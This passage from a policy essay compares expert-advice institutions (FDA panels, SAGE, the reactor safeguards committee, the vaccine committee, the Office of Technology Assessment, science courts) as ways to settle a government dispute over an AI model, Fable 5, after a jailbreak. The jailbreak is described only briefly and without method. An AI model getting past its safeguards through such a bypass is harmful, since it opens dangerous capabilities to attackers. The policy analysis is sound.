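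Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or taken money from one, so excluding all of them would leave a panel short of expertise. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that excluding people tied to only one side would be more useful. Still, drug panels are an imperfect guide for AI, because a few developers dominate the field and may share an interest in weak regulation.

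Disclosure before a meeting also misses payments made later. In *Hidden conflicts?* (2018), an investigation for *Science*, Charles Piller examined payments to 107 physicians who had voted on drugs that the FDA then approved. Over roughly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received at least $1 million. Companies have good reasons to hire leading specialists, so the payments don't prove that anyone sold a vote. But a member who expects such work has a reason to please the companies that might offer it.

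### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overruling a panel concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. It then analysed fuller data and found that high-dose patients in one trial had declined more slowly than those on a placebo, while patients in the other trial had not benefited. The company applied for approval based on the first trial.

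At the panel's meeting on 6 November 2020, the FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, given the other results. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. An FDA statistician had also objected. The agency approved the drug seven months later, on 7 June 2021.

It did so on different grounds from those the panel had considered. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, the FDA can accept an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, as long as the company runs another trial afterwards. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided this was enough. Three panel members resigned, angry partly because the FDA had told the panel at the meeting that it was not using amyloid as a stand-in for effectiveness.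 One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember. He later co-wrote research on how the FDA uses its panels, so that work comes partly from someone with a grievance, but the 3D Communications count is broadly consistent with it.

The FDA had the legal power to do this, and it had reasons. Patients had no treatment that slowed the disease, and how much uncertainty they should have to accept is a policy question. A related drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, and a panel endorsed it unanimously in 2023, so the agency's faith in amyloid looks less reckless than it did in 2021. The FDA's mistake was procedural, because it based its decision on a different question from the one the panel had answered and did not go back to ask the members whether lower amyloid predicted a benefit.

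The vote still had some effect, because it gave doctors and insurers a public, independent reading of the evidence, and many of them were sceptical of the drug. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, largely restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials in 2022, and Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024. A favourable vote would be less useful to a company whose AI model had been shut down by order, because its customers couldn't act on the committee's view.

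### A new group for each emergency

Britain's main emergency panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), meets when the government needs it and has no permanent membership. The government's chief scientific adviser normally chairs it and picks experts who suit the problem. It advised on swine flu in 2009 and on the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. It first met about covid on 22 January 2020, nine days before the government announced the first British cases, and met more than 100 times in about two years.

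At first the government did not disclose who sat on the committee. Officials said that secrecy protected members from threats and lobbying. In April 2020 the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings, raising suspicion that a political aide was shaping the scientific advice. The government published a list of participants in May and a large batch of minutes at the end of that month, four months after the first meeting. By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public.

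Critics also thought that SAGE relied too much on epidemic modellers and had too few people with experience of running public health services. Two House of Commons committees concluded in 2021 that ministers and their scientists had been prone to groupthink early in the pandemic, and that more experts from abroad might have challenged it. A chair who picks a group in a few days will tend to pick people the government already knows, so some narrowness may be unavoidable when a committee is formed quickly.

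Good advice also failed to produce prompt decisions. On 21 September 2020 SAGE recommended that ministers consider several measures for immediate introduction, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. Ministers chose milder restrictions, and the public saw the advice only three weeks later. England went into a national lockdown on 5 November. Ministers were entitled to disagree with SAGE because they had to weigh jobs and schooling as well as infections, but the delay in publishing meant that nobody outside government could ask them why they disagreed while the choice was still open. The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic later praised the speed and quality of SAGE's work but found that the government had not given it clear objectives.

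### A standing committee that the regulator cannot skip

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, by contrast, is a permanent group that reviews the safety of nuclear reactors. In 1956 it told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was not enough evidence that a novel reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the committee's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the committee legal status and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications.

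The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms and review applications to build and operate power reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoints the members and can reject their advice, but it can't skip their review when the statute requires one, and the committee's report becomes part of the public record of each case. The members also gain experience from one application to the next, whereas a group assembled for a single emergency has to learn the subject and how to work together at the same time.

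Such reviews take time, and President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 on reforming the NRC required the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the statutory minimum. The committee's licensing reviews were to focus on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy". The order also set an 18-month limit for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors.

There is a reasonable argument for limiting the committee's reviews to what is novel, since a second review of a familiar design may add months and find nothing. But somebody has to decide what counts as novel, and a regulator under a deadline has a reason to find that very little does. The limit would also save less time with AI, because a dispute over a frontier model will often concern an ability that no earlier model had. The statute did give the committee some protection, since only Congress could abolish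 it, though the president could order the NRC to shrink it.

### How the vaccine committee lost all its members

Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has recommended how Americans should use vaccines. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose director can adopt, change or reject its recommendations. Once the director adopts a recommendation, federal law requires insurers to cover the vaccine, so the committee's votes matter more than most official advice.

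On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine expert committee. In *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, Kennedy (2025) wrote that he was acting to avoid conflicts of interest at a time when Americans had lost trust in health agencies. Fierce Biotech's *RFK Jr.'s HHS ousts entire roster of CDC vaccine expert committee* reports that his department also gave a political reason. The Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in its last year, and the new administration could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028.

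The first reason would have been serious if the department had supported it, but its statement did not identify any conflicts among the members it was removing, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*. epocrates' *RFK Jr. abruptly dismisses all members of CDC vaccine panel* reports that Georges Benjamin, who led the American Public Health Association, called the dismissals a "coup". It also reports a warning from Bruce Scott, president of the American Medical Association, that dismantling a trusted scientific body while vaccination rates were falling could speed the return of preventable diseases. The second reason is harder to reject, since elected governments do appoint advisers. Even so, a government that replaces a whole expert committee to get its own majority is treating the committee's conclusions as political.

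Kennedy announced the first new members two days later. Over the following months the committee weakened the recommendations for covid vaccination and for giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee. It relied instead on discussions with officials in Washington and abroad and on a review of other countries' practices.

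The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had probably violated FACA's requirement for balance. Murphy found that only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, the votes that the CDC had adopted from three of the new committee's meetings, and the January cuts. He assessed balance partly against the committee's own membership balance plan, which set out the expertise it needed. GSA had stopped requiring such plans for new committees three months before the ruling.

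The government appealed only the suspension of the members. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, argued for the Justice Department that appointing an adviser harms nobody, because the committee's advice binds no one until the CDC director adopts it. They also objected that Murphy had suspended members whom he had not found unqualified, and warned that other judges might start vetting advisers across the government. The concern about vetting is legitimate, since judges are poorly placed to decide who counts as an expert. But if the argument about harm succeeded, the balance requirement would be very hard to enforce, because an official could fill a committee with allies and face a challenge only after its advice took effect.

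At the appeal hearing on 6 October, some judges questioned how Murphy had framed his order. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the committee had not met since his ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Without a quorum, it could not recommend newly licensed vaccines. The court restrained the government, but only nine months after the dismissals. Nearly seven months after the ruling, the country still had no working vaccine committee.

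### Where advice falls short in a dispute between two parties

If a committee had met on Fable 5 in June 2026, it could have made Commerce state exactly what it feared and made Anthropic explain its comparison with other models. Members with security clearances could have examined the National Security Agency's findings in a closed session. They could also have specified the experiment needed to distinguish a harmless bypass from a dangerous one. Even if the committee's vote had been only advisory, it would have produced a public finding that people could use in the next dispute.

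But Anthropic could not have called the meeting. Under FACA the agency decides whether to consult a committee, and here the agency was a party to the dispute. It would also have chosen the members and written the questions. FDA panels have the same weakness, but a drug company applies to the agency and must prove its drug works before selling it, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale when the government acted.

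The committee's opinion also would not have bound either side. If the members had found the jailbreak harmless, Commerce could have kept the controls anyway or, as the FDA did with aducanumab, justified them on another ground, such as doubts about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic could have kept disputing the facts if the members had found it dangerous. Neither side would have had to hand over evidence, since FACA gives committees no power to demand it from a company.

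Non-binding advice has advantages. Agencies are more willing to seek advice they can reject, and experts may speak more freely when they aren't responsible for the decision. Congress could fix some of the problems without making the advice binding. It could require a standing committee to meet within days of any order against a model, much as it required reactor reviews in 1957, and require the agency to publish a reasoned answer by a deadline. It could also let the committee raise concerns without being asked, as the EU's scientific panel on AI can.

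A duty to answer expert advice would be most useful if a court could enforce it. For many federal decisions, a company can ask a judge to set aside an action the agency failed to justify, and its case is stronger if the agency departed from expert advice without explaining why. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this kind of review, so a developer in Anthropic's position could win the committee's vote and still have no practical way to get its model back.

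## Could an office like Congress's Office of Technology Assessment settle such disputes?

An advisory committee works for the agency that consults it, which is a problem when that agency is a party to the dispute. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. A similar office could have examined the jailbreak of Fable 5 without answering to the Commerce Department. However, OTA's main studies took one to two years, and Congress could close the office just by ending its funding.

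### A board with six members from each party

In the 1960s members of Congress had to rely largely on executive agencies for information when judging pesticides, supersonic airliners and weapons. Charles Mosher, a Republican congressman, complained in 1972 that the agencies' experts left Congress "outmanned and outgunned". Kunkle argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995) that Congress's wish for advice independent of the executive branch was the most important reason for creating OTA.

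The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 put the office under a board of six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's members split evenly between the parties. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove him early. OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. By the end it had about 200 staff, many of them specialists on temporary contracts for particular studies.

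Unlike a federal advisory committee, OTA could demand evidence. Executive agencies had to give it information on request, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Because the board was evenly split between the parties, a subpoena needed at least one vote from each. But the act barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities. To test an AI model, it would have had to hire a contractor or rely on someone else's results, such as CAISI's.

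The even split did not protect OTA from suspicion at first. A Republican member left the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office, and board members had their own aides working inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) attributes OTA's recovery to greater distance between the board and staff. The board stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing expert panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep out of partisan fights.

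### Why a study took so long

A study usually began with informal conversations between OTA and the staff of a congressional committee. The chair then made a formal request, often with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA wrote a proposal, and its board decided whether to go ahead.

Next, OTA assembled a small project team and a panel of 12 to 20 outside experts and interested parties, who met two or three times. The team and its contractors collected data, visited sites and held workshops. They sent the draft to outside reviewers, sometimes as many as 100, and revised it. The director approved the final version and passed it to the board, which authorised its release.

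A full assessment took one to two years, according to *The OTA Legacy*, a record the Office of Technology Assessment compiled when it closed. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, put the average cost at $500,000. Most of the time went on gathering evidence, consulting experts and answering reviewers. The politicians on the office's board weren't the main cause of delay, since according to Warner they usually approved proposals with little debate and needed only about two weeks to review a finished report.

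The office also studied very broad questions. A typical report was 200 or 300 pages long and covered a technology's social and economic effects as well as whether it worked. It set out options for Congress without recommending one, and the panel members did not have to agree. Settling a dispute about what one AI model can do would require much less analysis.

OTA also offered quicker products, including briefings, workshops and background papers. In practice any member of Congress could request one of these, and the director could spend up to $30,000 on a question without the board's approval. The four House members who wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about Fable 5 could have asked such an office for a background paper.

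### The Pentagon asks for a withdrawal

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, as a shield against nuclear missiles. OTA expected questions from Congress, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee who later became defence secretary, to study whether lasers and similar weapons in space could provide such a shield. In November two senators, one from each party, asked OTA to publish his findings before a hearing the following April.

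Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, considered whether the new weapons could deprive the Soviet Union of the ability to destroy American society. He concluded that the prospect of such a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should rely on it. One of the senators released the paper on 24 April 1984, the day before the hearing. It was a background paper and cost $29,700, just under the director's limit, so the board did not have to approve it.

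On 4 June the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw Carter's paper. The Pentagon alleged "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", and experts at its missile-defence office and at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote detailed technical criticisms. Opponents also accused Carter of revealing classified information. He and his manager at OTA, Peter Sharfman, had shown a draft to an Army official, who warned them that parts were sensitive, but they had not obtained formal security clearance for it.

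Gibbons gave the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outsiders: Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former under secretary of defence. In telephone interviews, they praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it. Gibbons wrote to the board on 13 July, 39 days after Taft's request, and the paper stayed in print.

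Most of these details come from Warner, who was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and was hostile to the paper. He objected that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence, although he gave evidence only for Townes. His complaint is partly justified even if the reviewers were fair, because Gibbons was defending his own office's work and chose who would judge it. Because the interviews were by telephone, Carter and his critics also had no chance to question each other in front of the reviewers.

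Part of the dispute was about policy. Carter had judged the technology against a near-perfect defence, but a less effective one might still be worth building. The board had already ordered a full assessment of missile defence in March 1984. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*, the assessment found that a defence, combined with changes in how the United States deployed its missiles, could protect "a substantial fraction" of them from a Soviet first strike. OTA took 18 months to publish this study of what missile defence might be good for, whereas the review that decided whether to withdraw a paper took 39 days.

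Carter's technical judgement has held up fairly well. Physics Today's *Postscript* (1987) reported that the missile-defence programme had shifted its emphasis to weapons that destroy missiles by hitting them, with lasers and similar weapons mostly limited to picking out decoys. Sharfman, who had supervised Carter's work and so was hardly neutral, said in Reppert (1988), *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, that Carter's findings had become conventional wisdom. The change in the programme is consistent with his claim.

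OTA published another critical study of missile defence in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure* reported that OTA first had to send the study to the Pentagon for security clearance. The agency that ran the programme therefore controlled one step in publishing criticism of it. An office reviewing secret evidence about an AI model would have the same problem unless someone other than the agency in the dispute could clear its reports.

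### How Congress closed the office

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, conceded that OTA had done good work. But he argued that it duplicated the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits federal programmes; the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions; and the National Academies.

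Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Research Service was busy with members' requests. He had a point about expertise, since GAO later had to build up its own technology staff. This suggests that the office's work did not simply carry on elsewhere.

The complaint that OTA was too slow was harder to answer. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often came well after the decisions they were supposed to inform. OTA's supporters pointed to its briefings, testimony and shorter papers, but the full assessments were its main product.

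Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, partly because of its work on missile defence. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms accused it of being obsessed with proving Reagan's plan wrong. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later answered that OTA had simply said the technology would not work as claimed. Both men might have reacted differently to the same finding about a Democratic president's programme. Republicans had another reason to distrust OTA because Democrats had controlled the House throughout its existence.

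Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, proposed a compromise that would have cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved the work to the Congressional Research Service. The records conflict on the vote. According to a Senate committee report, the House adopted a transfer, but according to the Research Service's history, Houghton's amendment did not pass. The Senate committee opposed a merger because it thought this would harm the Research Service. The final spending law gave OTA only enough money to shut down, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

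The balanced board could stop one party from controlling OTA's studies, but it couldn't prevent the majority from cutting OTA's funding through an annual spending bill. In 1995 the House did not formally appoint its members to the board. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law but has no money or staff.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress had used it. This fits the political explanation, since an office with more users would have had more defenders. A body that ruled on AI disputes would have a harder time keeping defenders, because it would disappoint a government agency or a large company in almost every case.

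### What replaced it

GAO gradually took over technology assessment. In 2001 Congress asked it for a trial study by 15 June 2002. GAO published the study, on using biometrics at the border, in November 2002. It produced 16 such assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year, whereas OTA completed 15 to 20 a year in the mid-1980s.

In 2019 GAO set up a larger team, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140. The team also advises committees directly and publishes two-page explainers called Science & Tech Spotlights. The explainers help members of Congress understand a technology, but they aren't designed to decide which side is right in a dispute.

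GAO also depends on annual funding. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a proposal to cut GAO's budget by 49%, according to *OTA*, a page by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which is campaigning for OTA's return. A committee vote is only an early step, but it shows that the work is still vulnerable to budget cuts after moving to a larger agency.

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published a draft bill to give GAO's team a firmer legal basis. Under the bill, as described in the commission's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026), the team would recruit AI specialists and supply short memos and briefings, classified if necessary. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would add a science and technology adviser for Congress.

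An October 2026 bill goes further and would re-create OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026), the bill's five sponsors include a Republican, Jay Obernolte, while only Democrats sponsored the versions introduced in the previous two Congresses. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year.

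Experts borrowed from AI companies would know the current models well, but an engineer who expects to return to one of those companies within the year has a conflict of interest in a dispute about that company or a competitor.

The bill specifies no funding, and it had about two months to pass before the session ended. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) had asked for $6 million to restart OTA, less than a fifth of its 1995 budget adjusted for inflation. That might pay for a small staff to write briefings, but probably not for much independent testing of frontier models.

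### Could the work take weeks?

Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, and that office produced a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Six months is fast for a parliamentary study of a whole technology, but it is about three times the interval between recent versions of Claude Opus.

The review of Carter's paper is a better guide to how fast an office could assess one disputed claim. Gibbons already had a finished paper and written objections, and he consulted three people who knew the subject. In an AI dispute, the equivalent documents would be the government's test report and the developer's reply. An office with reviewers on call could plausibly assess these in two or three weeks if it left out policy options and most outside review. It would also need to shorten the board's usual two-week review or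 publish without it.

Leaving out those steps would expose the office to criticism. Carter's paper had skipped the board's approval and formal security clearance, and both omissions gave his critics grounds for attack. Warner recommended that OTA print the criticised agency's comments with its reports, as GAO did. A fast office could print comments from both sides and give them a few days to submit them. This would not delay the report much, and readers could see which objections the office had failed to answer.

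Reviewing documents also can't replace a missing experiment. In the Fable 5 dispute, reviewers could have told Congress that nobody had published a test of the bypass on harder tasks, but an office like the old OTA would have had no laboratory to run one in.

Even a conclusive report would have been only advice to Congress, so it would not have put Fable 5 back on sale. If it had taken as long as the Carter review, it would have arrived three weeks after the government lifted the controls.

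### What the office could do before a dispute

OTA hired Carter about a year before the hearing at which senators discussed his findings. An office for AI could likewise do the slow work before a dispute begins. It could pay universities to measure how well beginners and experts carry out certain cyberattacks with tools already on sale, and to repeat the measurements every few months. If a government then complained about a model like the hypothetical Tern, testers would already have a baseline and would need to measure only the new model.

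The office could also recruit reviewers in advance, obtain their security clearances and publish their financial interests. That would avoid the long search for members that delays new advisory committees. The office could also agree with government agencies on who may remove classified passages from a report, and how quickly. OTA and the Pentagon began drafting such a procedure only after they quarrelled over Carter's paper.

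Developers would need similar rules for trade secrets and for safeguard details that attackers could exploit. The office would have the best chance of getting both sides to accept these rules before a dispute, when neither side knew which rules would favour it.

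## Can a science court separate the facts from the politics?

Ashton Carter and his Pentagon critics never questioned each other in front of the outsiders who reviewed his paper on missile defence. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who headed an industrial research laboratory in Massachusetts, had argued since the 1960s that opposing experts should question each other in public, before neutral scientists who would rule only on the facts. Journalists called his idea a science court. The US government came close to trying it in 1977, but no full trial took place. Smaller trials suggest that experts can separate facts from policy fairly easily once they write their claims down, but getting both sides to take part is much harder.

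### From "mixed decisions" to a presidential task force

Kantrowitz used the term "mixed decisions" for those in which a government must combine new science with political or moral judgement before scientists agree. Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz thought advisory committees handled these decisions badly, because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. In a 1967 article, he recommended separating the scientific questions from the political and moral ones, keeping the judges separate from the advocates, and publishing the results. The article attracted little notice, and in 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of distinguished scientists as judges to the proposal.

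Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, had independently proposed much the same procedure in 1973, after studying disputes over nuclear power and fluoridated water. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls that the experts in those disputes failed to address each other's arguments. He began working with Kantrowitz, although he was always less certain than Kantrowitz that the idea would work. Most of the evidence on the smaller trials comes from Mazur, who was one of the court's designers, though a fairly self-critical one.

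In 1976 President Ford's administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz to work out the details of a science court. Kantrowitz preferred the name "Institution for Scientific Judgment". Mazur thought the nickname "science court" was damaging because it made people think of Galileo's time, when the authorities could dictate that the sun went round the earth.

### How the court would have worked

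The task force published its procedure that August in *Science Court Experiment* (1976). A government body with a decision to make would choose an issue, such as whether the artificial sweetener saccharin causes cancer, and pay for the inquiry. The court would invite interested groups to apply to argue each side, much as agencies select contractors, and would appoint a case manager for each. It would appoint at least three judges, all established scientists from neighboring fields, who could follow the evidence but would be less likely to have already taken a side. A neutral referee would run the proceedings.

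Each case manager would then list factual claims, with evidence for each. The judges would remove value judgements such as "Saccharin is too dangerous to sell", but could keep a claim about how many cancers a given daily dose causes. Each side would accept or challenge every claim on the other's list, and the claims both sides accepted would go straight into the final report. The referee would try to settle the rest by mediation, often by getting the case managers to reword vague or exaggerated claims.

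Only the claims still in dispute would reach the public hearing, where the two sides would question each other's evidence in front of the judges. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, considers cross-examination the best thing the court could borrow from the law. It frustrated him to read two learned discussions of an issue that reached opposite conclusions without addressing each other's arguments. The task force had not settled how much of the questioning should be in writing. Kantrowitz wanted to avoid "the petty drama of verbal clashes", according to Physics Today's *Funds per physicist drop at PhD-granting universities* (1976).

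The judges would finish by publishing the agreed facts, their opinions on the challenged claims, and a list of questions that nobody yet knew enough to answer, with suggestions for research. They would not recommend a policy. In an exchange of letters that summer, Hurwitz and Kantrowitz agreed that this restraint was necessary, and Kantrowitz added that value-laden statements would destroy the court's influence.

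The science court's report would have had no legal force, like the advice of an advisory committee. But the agency writes the questions that an FDA panel votes on, whereas the two sides in a science court would write the claims, and an agency that was party to the dispute would have to defend its own.

### Why the full trial never took place

About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as its best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial run. Jurs cites one observer who thought the opponents were clearly in the minority and another who thought the meeting had decided nothing. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed an experiment, and the National Science Foundation seemed ready to pay for it.

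Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president that month. He had supported the general principle, but his administration had other priorities and the plan lapsed. Kantrowitz later complained that neither the politicians nor the scientists in Washington wanted to help create an institution that "might not be easy to control". He may have been right, but it also seems that no agency needed the court enough to fight for it.

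The best chance of a real case came in Minnesota. Two electric utilities planned a 172-mile high-voltage line across the west of the state. Federal agencies refused to let it follow the interstate highways, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas, so the utilities proposed routes that ran diagonally across farmers' fields. Governor Rudy Perpich's staff identified three disputes: compensation, whether the utilities had followed the law, and health and safety. They thought the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third.

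The utilities liked that scope. The farmers wanted the court to consider other matters, such as whether the state needed the line at all, where else it could go, and the use of legal powers to take their land. They also wanted Governor Perpich to be the judge. He rejected both requests in the spring of 1978, and the court never met, according to Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978).

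Barry Casper, a physicist at Carleton College in Minnesota, and his colleague Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed farmers involved in the protest. They concluded that health had never been the main grievance. Farmers had raised it partly because official procedures such as environmental impact statements let them, and partly because an uncertain threat to health is useful for organising a protest. The farmers objected most to losing land without their consent for a public need that they doubted, and they saw the court as a forum for "peripheral technical issues". Casper was hardly neutral, since he later ran for lieutenant governor on the issue, and an aide to Perpich insisted that health and safety were by far people's main stated concerns. But both accounts could be true, because people tend to voice the complaints that a procedure allows.

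Kantrowitz replied that a broader forum was possible, as long as the science court handled only the factual part. He also thought the attempt had failed because the governor could not compel anyone to take part. His reply doesn't fully meet the farmers' objection, because a finding that the line was harmless would have weakened their protest without addressing their reason for it.

Officials' complaints about Fable 5 were similarly mixed, and a science court could have dealt only with the jailbreak. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concludes from the Minnesota case that such a court would be useful for narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once the argument has spread to the public. If so, a science court on Fable 5 should have taken place before the government shut the model down.

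### What happened in the smaller trials

Mazur tested the early steps of the procedure by post. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had been warning that electromagnetic fields from new high-voltage lines in New York might harm people. Mazur refereed between them and four experts who thought the lines were safe. The two sides had argued from 1974 to 1977, partly in the same state hearings, with almost no direct contact.

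Becker and Marino began with three claims: that the fields could cause biological effects in humans, that they were likely to, and that nobody could show such effects to be harmless. Most of the other experts called the list vague and untestable. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) largely accept the criticism. "Biological effects" covers almost anything, so an opponent could refute the first claim only by ruling out every conceivable effect. In the second, "likely" has no clear threshold. An opponent could refute the third only by proving that no hazard exists, which is close to impossible.

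The revised list was much more specific. It predicted that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a given design would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. It named measurements for each, such as weight, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four opponents found this specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it "almost impossible to judge". He wanted the exact field strength and a complete list of measurements, because otherwise Becker and Marino could answer every negative result by proposing another measurement. The fourth did not comment.

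Becker and Marino had believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have biological effects. That disagreement disappeared when he told Mazur that he did not hold that view.

But the experts who thought the lines were safe refused to go on to a debate. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Another feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments a credibility they did not deserve. This account comes partly from the experts' opponents, since Marino and Becker co-wrote it, although Mazur had acted independently of them during the exercise.

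Kantrowitz ran a few live hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth. Their subjects included the health effects of chemicals leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and the missile-defence programme that Carter had criticised. The hearings were more like college seminars than trials, although participants had to keep policy out of the discussion. Mazur reports that they worked well and that most of the audience seemed to find them educational. They are weak evidence about a dispute over a commercial product, because the participants had much less to lose than the parties to such a dispute would.

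More was at stake in the spring of 1977, when federal energy officials used a version of the procedure to compare eleven designs for nuclear fusion reactors. They thought ordinary peer review would take too long. "Advocates", usually people who had helped develop a design, defended it. "Critics" looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored the physics, the engineering and the desirability of the finished reactor. The desirability score went beyond the facts as Kantrowitz would have defined them. James Decker, who chaired the committee that organised the review, was pleased with it overall, but told Physics Today that some critics had not taken the job seriously enough.

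The prospect of a science court seems to have once been enough to bring about agreement. In early 1977, the editor of a leading cancer journal proposed holding one on routine X-ray screening of women for breast cancer. He later reported that the possibility had pushed the relevant medical societies to agree on guidelines.

### How the objections fare against the trials

The most common objection was that nobody can separate facts from values. Mazur's first lesson was that this had never been a serious problem in practice. At Love Canal, for instance, participants could ask whether the chemicals had made the neighbours ill without deciding what anyone owed them. He concedes that every statement involves some values. He thinks it is enough to remove those that lead people who favour different policies to assert different facts, and that the rest can stay because they do not affect the decision.

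The trials support him about how to word a question, but they do not resolve Casper's narrower objection, raised in 1976, that choosing the question is itself a political act. The Minnesota case broke down over that choice. Martin adds that experts often fill gaps in the evidence with assumed numbers, and that each assumption involves a decision about how to act in ignorance. He does not think this makes the exercise hopeless, but he wants the experts to identify these assumptions and explain how much the answer depends on them.

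Mazur's second lesson was that the two sides disagreed about less than anyone had thought. He considered the most useful product of the trials to be the list of agreed facts, along with a shorter list of disputed ones. Drawing up these lists could be quick. A referee could have asked each side for a list when they met in Washington three days after the Fable 5 shutdown.

The government's claim that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's abilities would have drawn the same criticism as Becker and Marino's first list, because it did not specify which abilities the jailbreak unlocked or how reliably. After redrafting, it might have become a claim that Fable 5, with Amazon's technique and at most 20 attempts, could write a working attack on a named type of system when GPT-5.5 could not. Anthropic could have accepted or denied that version.

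Companies can also make claims that nobody can refute. Mazur and colleagues quote a scientist who asserted that supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", a claim that even a tiny reduction would confirm. A developer that has not looked very hard for danger can just as safely report "no evidence" of it. A referee should make the developer specify what it tested and what result would have changed its conclusion.

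Other critics feared that a science court would become an authority that nobody dared to contradict. Some compared it with the censorship of Galileo or with Orwell's *1984*. Critics also expected the public to overlook the qualifications in its rulings, and researchers with minority views to lose their funding. The small trials can't show whether these fears were justified, because Mazur's stopped before any judge was involved and he mentions no verdicts from the university hearings. In the power-line dispute, however, an expert on the establishment side worried that a science court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. A procedure that gives two hospital researchers an equal hearing may threaten scientific authority more than strengthen it.

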